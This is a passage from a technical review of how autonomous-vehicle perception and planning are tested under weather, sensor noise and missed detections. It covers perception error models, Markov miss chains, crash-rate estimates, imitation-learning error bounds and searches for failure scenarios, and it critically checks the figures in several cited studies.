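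The researchers then gave the models completely black images, and GPT-4o's score rose to 50.0. It could guess from the wording of a question, which might name the camera and an object's position in the picture. Another model, LLaVA-1.5, answered "going ahead" whatever the image contained. The models had seemed resistant to noise partly because they were not using the image at all.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers favoured questions that GPT-4o could already answer, which makes comparisons with GPT-4o doubtful. The black image is still a very good control. If a model "detects" the hatchback equally well with the camera covered, its score under glare doesn't measure how well it sees through glare.

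Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, used a test criterion closer to actual driving. Their simulated car approaches a stop sign at 48 km/h, and five image detectors must reach an average confidence of 0.75 while the car still has room to stop comfortably, a distance they put at 25.55 metres. They tested 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and how much of the sign was hidden, then 1,056 harsher ones. Among the weather settings, fog and low light harmed detection most.

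Even in clear weather, a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign kept the average confidence near zero at the stopping distance. The average passed 0.75 only within about 13.5 metres. On a rainy night with the same ambulance, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, then dropped to 0.55 three metres later. A planner that started braking at 0.68 might release the brake at 0.55.

Two details weaken the weather results. The study used the dry-road stopping distance throughout, although its formula gives 50.7 metres at this speed on wet asphalt, so the rain tests were too lenient. The case described as severe sun glare places the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, where it cannot shine into a lens, and also uses a sign with altered colour and texture. The altered sign got the same confidence at the stopping distance, about 0.40, with the sun high in a clear sky, so the alteration probably explains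 most of the failure.

Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly blocked by a person. At 40 km/h, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance. The members of the ensemble that mistook a turbine blade for roadside had also all given the same wrong answer.

### Newer tests of end-to-end driving models

A stop-sign test measures only detection, but with a model that plans a path directly from images, a team can measure how the path changes. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) did this with Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, where both researchers work. The model plans a path of 64 points over the next 6.4 seconds and outputs a one-sentence explanation of it. The researchers ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes with eight perturbations: four levels of random noise, two of fog, one darkening and one brightening.

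The heaviest noise raised the average displacement error only from 2.00 metres on clean images to 2.30 metres, but it changed the model's explanation in 53% of scenes. In one example, the explanation changed from keeping distance from a vehicle directly ahead to continuing because nothing needed attention. Following a vehicle had the lowest error of any task on clean images, 1.75 metres, but was one of the two tasks that suffered most from noise.

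Priyadershi and Frtunikj also report that 71% of plans moved by more than 5 metres under the heaviest noise, which they consider enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed. This doesn't follow from their formula, which squares the shift at each of the 64 points, adds the squares and takes the square root. A result of 5 metres therefore means a typical shift of 5/√64, or about 63 centimetres. If the shift grows steadily along the path, the last point is about 1.1 metres off, which could still be serious but is far less than several lanes.

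The weather settings are also questionable. The paper equates fog settings of 0.3 and 0.7 with visibilities of about 500 and 100 metres. Under the visibility rule V = 3.912/α, the second setting would have to be five times the first, but it is only about 2.3 times as large. The paper simulates sun glare by multiplying every pixel by 1.6, which, unlike real glare, preserves contrast until pixels saturate. The small loss of 0.06 metres under this perturbation is therefore weak evidence about performance in low sun.

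The same weather can affect two models very differently. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), artificial snow left UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model, with an average path error of 1.18 metres and another model, ST-P3, with 7.69 metres. When the models adjusted themselves to the snow during use, UniAD's path error fell to 1.13 metres and its collision rate on the recordings fell from 0.97% to 0.84%. ST-P3's path error fell by 15%, to 6.54 metres, but its collision rate nearly halved, from 6.58% to 3.43%. Measuring path error alone would therefore have understated ST-P3's improvement.

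All these path errors come from recordings, and errors on recordings are not a reliable way to rank good models. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five end-to-end models without added noise. VAD had the smallest path error on recordings, but UniAD did best when the models drove in simulation. The model with the largest error on recordings also drove worst, so open-loop tests can apparently still identify a bad model.

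### Simulated, mixed and real tests of a small car

Simulation allows closed-loop testing but introduces its own errors. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured these errors with a small model car on indoor tracks. They tested an end-to-end steering network trained on real camera images and a modular system that found obstacles with a depth sensor. Each system had to stay on the track and avoid two obstacles.

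The researchers repeated the drives in four ways. In the first, everything was real. In the second, everything was simulated. In the third, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. The fourth, called mixed reality, inserted virtual objects into real sensor data. On an easy course, all four agreed that both systems were fine. The table gives the number of failed runs on a harder course and in an unfamiliar room:

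| System and course | All real | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, an end-to-end system failed in simulation but worked in reality, while a modular system passed in simulation but failed half the time in reality. The end-to-end system failed in simulation because of a knowledge gap that matters only there. Its network had learned from real images, and the simulated ones looked different. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, simulated images with obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed images scored 0.93. The new room had real surroundings that the network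 had never seen and that the simulator apparently failed to reproduce.

The modular system's errors came from its sensor data. When given the true positions of the obstacles, its planner completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The simulated depth data had been too clean to cause the failures.

The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same throttle commands, its distance was off by 0.87 metres when the real car travelled 2.87 metres. Using the real car with simulated sensors removed nearly all of that error, but the end-to-end system still failed, so on this track differences in the images mattered more to that system than differences in motion.

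With so few runs, the difference between two failures in eight and four in eight could be chance, but five failures in five against none is hard to dismiss. The simulator was also less realistic than the best commercial ones, though Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems, to a different degree, with industrial simulators and full-size cars.

### 72 perturbations on a full-size car

Two of the same researchers then helped make the most direct comparison so far between tests on recordings and tests on the road. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) fitted a Volkswagen Passat with software that corrupts live sensor data before it reaches the driving system. They collected 31 lidar perturbations and 41 camera perturbations, though their results section gives the camera total as 42.

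The camera system is a steering network modelled on Nvidia's 2016 prototype. The team trained it on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the test street. The lidar system removes ground points, uses a geometric rule to group neighbouring points into boxes, and plans a path around the boxes. It has no trained detector, so its failures cannot come from missing training data and instead show how corrupted measurements affect a system with fixed rules.

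The team first applied every perturbation at every severity to a 128-second recording containing 3,840 images and 640 lidar scans. Most camera perturbations had a small average effect, but nearly all produced at least one steering command off by more than a sixth of a turn of the steering wheel. The largest error was over half a turn for 17 of the 42.

The next test measured how fast the perturbations ran on the car's computer, with limits of 33 milliseconds per camera image and 200 milliseconds per lidar scan. Five camera perturbations were too slow, including those simulating fog, rain and the random arrival of photons. Eleven lidar perturbations exceeded the limit at least some of the time. One physically based snow model took about 35 seconds per scan.

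The researchers therefore wrote fast substitutes for lidar weather. Their version of fog deletes points at random, with distant points more likely to be deleted, and adds a few false points near the car. Under this rule, a hatchback loses its points gradually as it gets farther away, whereas in uniform real fog all its echoes weaken together and may vanish at about the same distance. The substitute was also harsher, with the lidar system retaining an average of 77% of its detections across severities, compared with 88% and 95% under two physically based fog models. The substitute caused a collision at every severity tested on the road, but the gentler models might not have.

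For the road tests, the car drove at 20 km/h along part of a 450-metre public street with curves, no lane markings and parked cars jutting into the lane. Over 119 runs, the team started each perturbation at its highest severity and lowered the severity after each failure.

For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on the recording and failure on the road was 0.56. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. Results on the recordings partly predicted results on the road, but not well enough to choose what to test there. None of the five worst camera cases on the recording was among the five worst on the road, and for lidar the overlap was two out of five.

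The lack of overlap is less damning than it sounds. The 119 runs work out at about one for each combination of perturbation and severity. Most combinations therefore either failed or didn't, and dozens of failures tie for worst place. Individual cases are better evidence of the mismatch:

| Sensor | Perturbation | Average effect on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Filter that keeps only fine detail | Squared steering error 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route at the highest severity |
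| Camera | Coarser pixels | Squared steering error 0.10 | Left its path after 72% of the route at the highest severity |
| Camera | Random Gaussian noise | Squared steering error 0.10 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Camera | Raindrops | Squared steering error 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Camera | Sun glare | Squared steering error 1.27 | Turned too little in a bend at the three highest severities |
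| Lidar | Random thinning of points | 74% of detections retained | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Lidar | Impulse noise | 96% of detections retained | Failed at all three severities |

The first three rows have the same error on the recording but three different results. The results for Gaussian noise and sun glare also support the warning against using independent noise as a stand-in for glare, because the car handled the heaviest random noise but not medium glare.

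Feedback explains part of the mismatch. In a recording, the car stays where a competent driver put it, however badly the network steers, but on the road small errors can build up and make the car drift, a problem the Nvidia team countered with shifted images. Where an error happens also matters. Failures clustered at a few places, such as the bends in the middle of the route, and the same steering error might have done no harm on a straight stretch.

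Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that short gaps in detection cause the lidar failures. They noticed parked cars vanishing and reappearing from one scan to the next, even though the system detected at least 94% of vehicles within five metres in the runs that succeeded. This fits the motorway simulations in which a car ahead vanished for under half a second. Phantom obstacles are another possible cause, because noise adds points that the geometric rule may group into objects. Retention would not reveal them, since it counts only lost objects.

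The average cross-track error on the road can also be misleading, because it covers only runs that succeeded. Artificial snowflakes had the lowest average of any camera perturbation, 0.35 metres, because the car failed at four of the five severities and only the mildest was included.

### Retraining with corrupted images

The team also used the perturbations to improve the camera system. For every training image they added a copy with a random perturbation at a random severity, roughly doubling the dataset, and trained the network further. They then drove the original and retrained versions along the whole street in real bad conditions, three times each:

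| Condition | Original: completed runs | Retrained: completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In glare, the original network collided on every run, twice within the first 14% of the route. Across the four bad conditions, it completed one of its 12 runs, while the retrained network completed all 12. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, but 12 successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five.

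This is the study's strongest result, and it helps identify the cause of the failures. Only the training differed between the two networks, since the camera and the sun were the same. The glare images must have contained enough information to steer by, which the original network had not learned to use. The training helped even though the artificial glare and mud didn't look very realistic.

The retrained network also kept closer to the clean path in clear weather, with an average error of 1.02 metres instead of 1.18, so part of the gain may come from more training or more varied images in general. The experiment lacked a control copy retrained for equally long without the perturbations, which would have separated the two effects.

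The setting was also narrow, since the team trained and tested the network on the same street, though in different seasons. The network's design is ten years old, and a modern network trained on glare from many cities may benefit less from artificial glare or may fail in other ways. The lidar results come from a geometric rule and may not hold for a learned detector.

For the running example, the biggest limitation is that the camera network, like Nvidia's prototype, only steers, so it cannot brake for a stopped vehicle. The speed was also low. During a one-second error, a car travels 5.6 metres at 20 km/h, but 20 metres at the speed of the car heading for the hatchback.

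## Simulating how perception errors become collisions

To learn how often a missed detection ends in a crash at 20 m/s, a team needs thousands of test runs toward a stopped car, far more than it can stage on a road. Simulation can supply them, but rendering realistic images and lidar scans for every run is slow. A faster method simulates only the perception errors that reach the planner, without simulating the sensors.

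### Replacing the sensors with their errors

A perception error model is a statistical model that turns the true scene into the faulty scene a perception system would report. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write it as

perceived scene = W + E

where W is the true list of objects and E is the error. The planner receives W + E and never sees W. The plus sign is loose notation, since an error can also delete an object. At each time step, a full model does the following:

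1. Take the true scene from the simulator, for example a hatchback 60 metres ahead with a speed of zero.
2. Decide whether perception misses each object.
3. Add false objects, each with a position and a lifetime.
4. Shift the position and speed of every object that perception detects.
5. Pass the resulting list to the planner, move the car, and repeat.

Each error should depend on the one before it. For position, a simple rule is

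new error = ρ × old error + σ√(1 − ρ²) × z

where σ is the usual size of the error, ρ is its correlation from one step to the next, and z is a fresh random number with a standard deviation of 1. The choice of ρ matters a lot if the planner estimates speed by comparing successive positions. With σ = 0.5 metres and ten reports a second, independent errors (ρ = 0) produce speed errors of about 7 m/s. With ρ = 0.9, the speed errors are only about 2.2 m/s, but the position stays wrong in the same direction for longer. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also includes a bounded bias, an offset that need not average out at all.

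Missed detections also persist, often because of the layout of the scene. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) compared random misses with realistic lidar misses at a similar average rate, in a system that used the detections to control traffic signals. A lorry ahead of the sensing car hid the same stretch of road for a long time, so the software treated it as empty and underestimated delays. Random misses did less harm because they were intermittent.

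Adding noise to raw images, as in the tests on recordings, runs the real perception network, so it can reveal failures that nobody has measured. A perception error model can only reproduce errors that the team has measured or thought of, so it can't reveal that the network mistakes a turbine blade for roadside. But it runs fast and lets the team directly set how long an object goes undetected, which is very hard to do by adding glare. It also treats sensor noise and knowledge gaps alike, since in both cases the hatchback is missing from the list of detected objects. The method needs such a list, so it doesn't suit a network like Nvidia's prototype, which has none.

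### A model in which misses last

The simplest model of misses that last across frames is a Markov chain with two states, detected and missed, in which the next state depends only on the present one. In the next frame, perception loses a detected object with probability a and finds a missed one with probability b.

A miss lasts exactly k frames with probability (1 − b)^(k−1) × b, which gives an average length of 1/b frames. Let m be the long-run share of frames with a miss. For m to stay constant, objects must become missed as often as they become detected:

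(1 − m) × a = m × b, so m = a/(a + b)

An engineer can therefore set both chances from two measurements. If perception misses the hatchback in 10% of frames and a miss lasts 5 frames on average, b is 0.2 and a is 0.2 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.022. The chance that a given frame and the n − 1 frames after it are all misses is

m × (1 − b)^(n−1)

If misses are independent, the chance of a detection is the same whatever happened before, so b equals 1 − m and the formula reduces to mⁿ.

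### Thirteen frames

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, perception can first detect the hatchback at 60 metres, and the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s². Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres. That leaves 27 metres, which the car covers in about 1.3 seconds. At 10 frames per second, perception has 13 frames to detect the hatchback.

If it misses 10% of frames independently, the chance of 13 misses in a row from the first frame is 0.1¹³, or 10⁻¹³. If misses last 5 frames on average, it is 0.1 × 0.8¹², or about 0.7%. Every row of this table has the same 10% share of missed frames:

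| Average length of a miss | Chance of 13 misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1.1 frames (independent) | 0.00000000001% |
| 2 frames | 0.002% |
| 5 frames | 0.7% |
| 10 frames | 2.8% |
| 20 frames | 5.4% |

A benchmark that counts missed frames would give all five systems the same score.

The calculation leaves out a good deal. It assumes that the car brakes fully as soon as perception reports the hatchback. With a reaction time of half a second, only 8 frames remain and the 0.7% becomes 2.1%. (Strictly, the fourteenth frame comes at 34 metres, so a car that reacted instantly would just stop after 13 misses. A delay of 0.04 seconds is enough to use up that margin.)

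The chain also starts at its long-run average, although a car that has just come into range has not yet been detected. If the chain starts from a miss instead, the chance is 0.8¹³, or 5.5%. Misses become rarer as the hatchback grows larger in the image, which would lower this figure. The chain also assumes that the chance of another miss doesn't depend on how long the car has been missed, but a smear on the lens may hide the car for the whole approach.

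Finally, the calculation ignores the possibility that perception may lose the hatchback again after detecting it, in which case the controller may have to restart its response. In the motorway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds, or 12 metres of travel at 20 m/s. The smallest time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds. In stop-and-go traffic, such losses led to fewer collisions, but the car came within a metre of an obstacle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally.

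### Error models with a complete driving program

*Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) connects the two-state chain to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, whose planner is more complicated than a rule to brake on sight. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light at 7, 10 or 15 m/s. The researchers varied the share of time the vehicle ahead was detected and the average time spent in each state, up to 10 seconds, and ran each experiment at least 30 times.

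The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The duration of the misses had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each miss was short enough. This agrees with the table above, and the planner used here had not been simplified to show the effect.

The result was different for a pedestrian crossing the road. Perception detected the pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes treated the detection as a new object. Without a continuous track, Apollo couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed or predict that their paths would cross. As the chance of losing the track approached 50% per frame, Apollo failed to brake. Frequent brief losses were therefore dangerous with a person about to enter the lane, but fairly harmless with the hatchback, which was already in the lane and whose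 position alone was enough reason to stop.

In another test, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, and Apollo failed no matter how small the position errors were. Better perception would not have helped, because the planner was at fault. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) found a similar problem in two newer planners. Even when given the true objects within the cameras' view, one planner succeeded in 89.7% of test events and the other in only 56.8%. A team should therefore test its planner with perfect perception first, or it may blame the sensors for crashes that would have happened anyway.

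The researchers chose the error rates by hand for the 2020 study, but for *PEM*, Piazzoni and colleagues measured them by running Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 recorded 20-second scenes, and comparing its output with the labelled objects. They divided the surroundings into cells 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, and grouped objects by how much of each was visible. Each combination of cell and visibility level had its own two-state chain and distribution of position errors, with seven parameters in all. Many cells contained few objects, so the researchers drew the estimates for those cells towards those of neighbouring cells.

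The researchers fitted three versions and ran each 500 times in three situations. They counted any run in which the car came within a metre of the obstacle as about as bad as a collision:

| Sensors | Pedestrian steps out | Following a vehicle | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others. It failed because it misjudged the pedestrian's position, so the planner did not predict a collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this error. The situation with both a pedestrian and a vehicle ahead was safer than the one with only a pedestrian, because the vehicle ahead made the car drive more slowly.

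These figures describe one version of one program, so they are weak evidence about cameras in general. The model also produces no false objects, because it computes errors only for objects that exist. The labels come only twice a second, so the fitted chains can hardly represent misses of a few tenths of a second, about the length that caused trouble on the simulated motorway. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that a proper validation would need physical tests. Such tests matter because simulated and real drives could give opposite results in the earlier small-car experiments.

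### From error rates to hours between crashes

A safety target usually takes the form of a crash rate, so engineers need to translate it into a requirement for perception. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, do this with the mean time between failures, where a failure is a collision. In its simplest form,

collision rate = rate of severe perception errors × probability of a dangerous situation

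and the mean time between failures is 1 divided by the collision rate. A severe error is one that could cause serious injury or death. A dangerous situation is one in which the error would lead to a crash, such as closing in on a slower vehicle.

The researchers estimated the second factor from drone recordings of German motorways. They counted a car as being in danger if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car could reach it in under five seconds:

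| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving | Probability of a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 |
| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 0.199, so about one severe miss in five would end in a collision. (The paper gives 0.176 at one point, but its later figures use 0.199.) German accident statistics imply about 130,000 hours of motorway driving per accident with severe or fatal injuries. To average 100,000 hours between collisions, a car could have one severe miss every 20,000 hours, or one every 200,000 hours to average a million.

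False alarms mattered much less in this setting. A phantom obstacle that made the car brake for one second could cause a severe rear-end crash only if the driver behind was less than 20 metres away at 130 km/h.

Oboril and colleagues then tried the formula on an academic lidar detector. In 1.4 hours of recordings, they found three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as a miss gives 12.1 misses per hour (the paper misprints this as "per second") and an estimated collision about every 0.4 hours.

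The researchers meant this detector only as an illustration, and nobody would rely on it alone to drive a car. Its estimated collision rate depends heavily on how the three misses are counted. If they count as three events instead of 17, the time between collisions rises to about 2.3 hours. With so few events, chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from a fifth of the measured rate to three times as high.

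The researchers acknowledge that their model ignores how long errors last. It treats one miss of 500 frames the same as 100 misses of 5 frames each, although the first would leave the hatchback undetected for the entire approach. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* does vary late detections separately from complete failures.

A harder problem is the assumption that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. Low sun dazzles human drivers as well as cameras, so it may cause both missed vehicles and sudden queues. Suppose half of all severe misses happen in low sun, where dangerous situations are twice as common as elsewhere. The collision rate is then about 50% higher than the formula gives. A team can correct for this by calculating the rate separately for low sun, if it has enough data from those conditions.

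### Injecting false perceptions at a junction

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of errors, including the false objects that *PEM* leaves out. It uses "hallucination" for any distortion of the scene that perception passes to the controller, including a missing vehicle. The simulated car had to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. A simple controller looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach it.

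The researchers ran the crossing 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with them. They report odds ratios, where the odds of a collision are its probability divided by the probability of no collision. Without injected errors, the odds were about 0.01. At such low odds, a ratio of 5 means a collision is roughly five times as likely.

| Injected error | Odds ratio for a collision |
|---|---|
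| A vehicle goes undetected | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blind | 4.92 |
| All directions are off by a fixed angle | 2.52 |
| A phantom vehicle appears | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| All distances are wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 (could be chance) |

The ranking depends heavily on this junction. Turning the perceived scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while turning it to the left made no clear difference. Errors that involved the third vehicle in the row, whether they hid it or added a phantom, lowered the odds to about a quarter of normal. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

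The experiment also compared intermittent errors with permanent ones. In intermittent runs, the software decided in every cycle, about 69 times a second, whether to apply the error. In permanent runs, it decided once at the start and kept the error on or off throughout. Both settings used the same probabilities, from 1% to 50%, so on average they distorted the same share of cycles. The odds ratio was 2.34 for intermittent errors and 3.86 for permanent ones, so concentrating the same amount of error into fewer runs caused more collisions, as one would expect from the Markov calculation.

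The injected errors can't account for the other main result. Nascimento and colleagues report that they reduced the average minimum distance to other vehicles from 8.62 to 7.02 metres, with a reduction of 1.73 metres for permanent errors. But the five probabilities average 18%, so about 82% of the permanent runs contained no injected error. To lower the overall average by 1.73 metres, the car would have had to come 9.5 metres closer on average in the remaining runs, which is more than the original 8.62 metres. Even at a probability of 1%, the reported reduction was 1.62 metres. Something else must have differed between the runs with the injection software on and those with it off.

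The collision figures look sounder because the odds at 1% were not clearly different from normal and rose steadily to 8.53 times normal at 50%. The researchers recommend that future studies report how many errors were activated.

### Small steering errors that feed on themselves

All these models keep the planner fixed and corrupt its input. A network that learned to drive by imitation can also make its own input worse, because each small steering error moves the car towards positions that the training images barely cover, where the network may steer even worse.

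A toy calculation shows how much the outcome depends on whether the network corrects its errors. Suppose each step multiplies the existing sideways error by g and adds 2 centimetres. If the network steers back towards the centre, with g = 0.9, the error settles at a harmless 20 centimetres. If it steers further away, with g = 1.1, the error reaches 3.3 metres after 30 steps, or three seconds at ten steps a second, which puts the car in the next lane.

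Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over situations the expert encounters, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the network's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

T² × ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the network never recovers, it loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying the two and summing over t gives an expected loss of at most T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected loss is about 5 steps, and the bound is 10. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises the loss to about 19 and the bound to 40.

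Quadratic growth is an upper limit that a given car may not reach, though Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do. The extra cost grows only in proportion to T if an expert who took over after a mistake could recover within a few steps and the network's error rate stays at ε in the situations its own driving leads to.

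The DAgger algorithm trains a network to recover from its own mistakes. The network drives, an expert supplies the correct action for every situation it reaches, and engineers retrain it on all the data collected so far. Nvidia trained on shifted images for a similar purpose, without letting the network drive. No method of this kind helps when even the expert can't recover from a mistake.

The bound is also less relevant to crashes than its fame suggests. It limits total cost, and depending on how the engineer defines cost, a collision may add as little as one step's cost or as much as that of all the remaining steps. Because ε is measured on situations the expert encountered, the bound doesn't cover a sunset that was absent from the demonstrations. It also quickly becomes uninformative. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit is 100, which is the cost of getting every step wrong.

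A steering angle can take any value, so a network almost never matches the expert exactly, and ε in the strict sense is close to 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, rather than quadratically. This happens to any smooth, deterministic imitator in systems they constructed, even though the expert is smooth and the systems naturally settle down after a disturbance. The demonstrations fit two possible systems, and steering that stabilises one destabilises the other. In their simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually did better than every learned controller they tried.

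These systems are deliberately hard, and Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation works well if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. Another remedy, which reduced the growth of errors in their simulations, is to have the network output several actions at once and carry them all out before using a new image. In traffic, however, a car moving at 20 m/s that carried out eight actions at ten per second would travel 16 metres without responding to a new image.

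### Planning for imperfect perception

A planner can be designed to expect misses. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, did this for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. They modelled perception as a two-state Markov chain with added random noise and gave the controller a separate rule for each state:

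- vehicle detected: acceleration = −2.61 × distance error − 1.76 × speed difference
- vehicle missed: acceleration = −2.52 × speed difference

The distance error is how much too close the car is, in metres, and the speed difference is how much faster it is going than the vehicle ahead. The car never treats a miss as a clear road. If it is 1 m too close and going 1 m/s faster than the vehicle ahead, it brakes at 4.4 m/s² while it can detect that vehicle and at 2.5 m/s² during a miss.

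The researchers had to choose these numbers so that errors provably stay under control. They defined a weighted sum of squared errors, with different weights for the two states, and required this sum to fall on average whenever it is large. Nothing corrects the distance during a miss, so the expected return to detection has to offset the drift. The design method searches for numbers that meet this requirement in both states and keep the remaining error small.

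Simulations compared the new controller with three others, using 500 runs per method. Each failure to detect the vehicle ahead lasted 0.25 seconds on average. When perception missed the vehicle about 11% of the time, all four methods kept the car under control. When perception missed it about 43% of the time and the vehicle ahead kept changing speed, only the new controller did, and the simulations with the other methods included collisions.

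The test favoured the new design, since its simulated misses followed the same kind of chain that the controller was built for. The guarantee also limits only the average squared error, so occasional large errors are still possible. If that average were 1 square metre and the car was meant to stay 5 metres behind, the guarantee would allow up to a 4% chance, at any given moment, that the error was large enough to close the gap.

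Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the controller must be given the miss rates and noise levels in advance, although these change with weather and light, and that it does not handle bias. They also assume that the car can still estimate the other vehicle's speed during a miss. If the camera lost the vehicle in glare, the car would have to rely on its last estimate.

For the stopped hatchback, the main problem is that the controller can't keep its distance from a vehicle that perception has never detected. Driving more slowly in low sun would help more. At 15 m/s the car needs only 19 metres to stop, so perception has 27 frames in which to detect the hatchback instead of 13. With misses that last 5 frames on average, the chance of missing it in every frame falls from 0.7% to 0.03%. But if a smear covers the hatchback for the whole approach, the extra frames don't help, and the car still hits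 it, though at a lower speed.

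## Searching for the contexts in which the system fails

The calculations for the stopped hatchback began with a context that the team already knew was dangerous. Engineers can look for others by simulating random scenarios and waiting for a crash, but this wastes nearly all the runs. If the chance of a crash is 0.7%, as calculated for misses that last five frames on average, ten crashes take more than 1,400 runs. At five minutes a run, which is realistic for CARLA, the search takes five days of computing. If only one random scenario in a hundred contains a stopped vehicle in low sun, the search takes 500 days.

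The safer a system is, the more random simulations it takes to measure how often it crashes. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) simulated a car that had to brake when the vehicle ahead stopped abruptly. They ran 10,000 random simulations and saw no crashes. For N runs and a crash probability of μ, the relative error of the estimated crash rate is about 1/√(Nμ), so measuring a one-in-a-million probability to within 1% would take ten billion runs.

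### A search step by step

A search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one:

1. Choose the parameters and their limits. Some describe the context, such as the car's speed, the height of the sun and the position of the stopped vehicle. Others describe the perception error, such as when a miss begins and how long it lasts. The limits should come from the operational design domain and from measured errors, or the search will propose impossible tests.
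2. Connect the driving software to a simulator that can set these parameters.
3. Choose a safety measure that changes gradually, such as the minimum distance to the hatchback.
4. Let an algorithm propose the next test.
5. Repeat every apparent failure, say 20 times with the same settings, and record how often it happens.

The algorithm uses the safety measure to direct its search. At 20 m/s, with the same 60-metre detection range and 6 m/s² braking as before, a miss of half a second leaves a gap of 17 metres, a miss of one second leaves 7 metres, and a miss of 1.4 seconds causes a crash. The shrinking gap shows that longer misses are worse, but a search that recorded only crashes would treat the two shorter misses as equally safe.

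### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search starts by simulating a set of random scenarios. It keeps the ones that score as most dangerous, then swaps parts between them and changes some values at random to produce the next generation.

A search for failures can find the same one many times. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, examined 100 consecutive steps of an earlier tool, AV-Fuzzer, and found that most of its collisions were of the same type. The tool scored scenarios by how close the vehicles came to each other, so it generated almost all later scenarios from a few near-collisions.

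Chen and colleagues first search for scenarios with many conflicts, meaning moments when two vehicles reach the same place within a short time of each other, and then try to turn those conflicts into collisions. On a straight road with Apollo as the driving software, their method found up to 12 types of collision in a single run, compared with 6 for AV-Fuzzer and 10 for MOSAT. The method changes how other vehicles drive but not the perception system's output, so it would not find the effect of glare on the hatchback unless the team added perception errors to the parameters.

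### Adaptive stress testing

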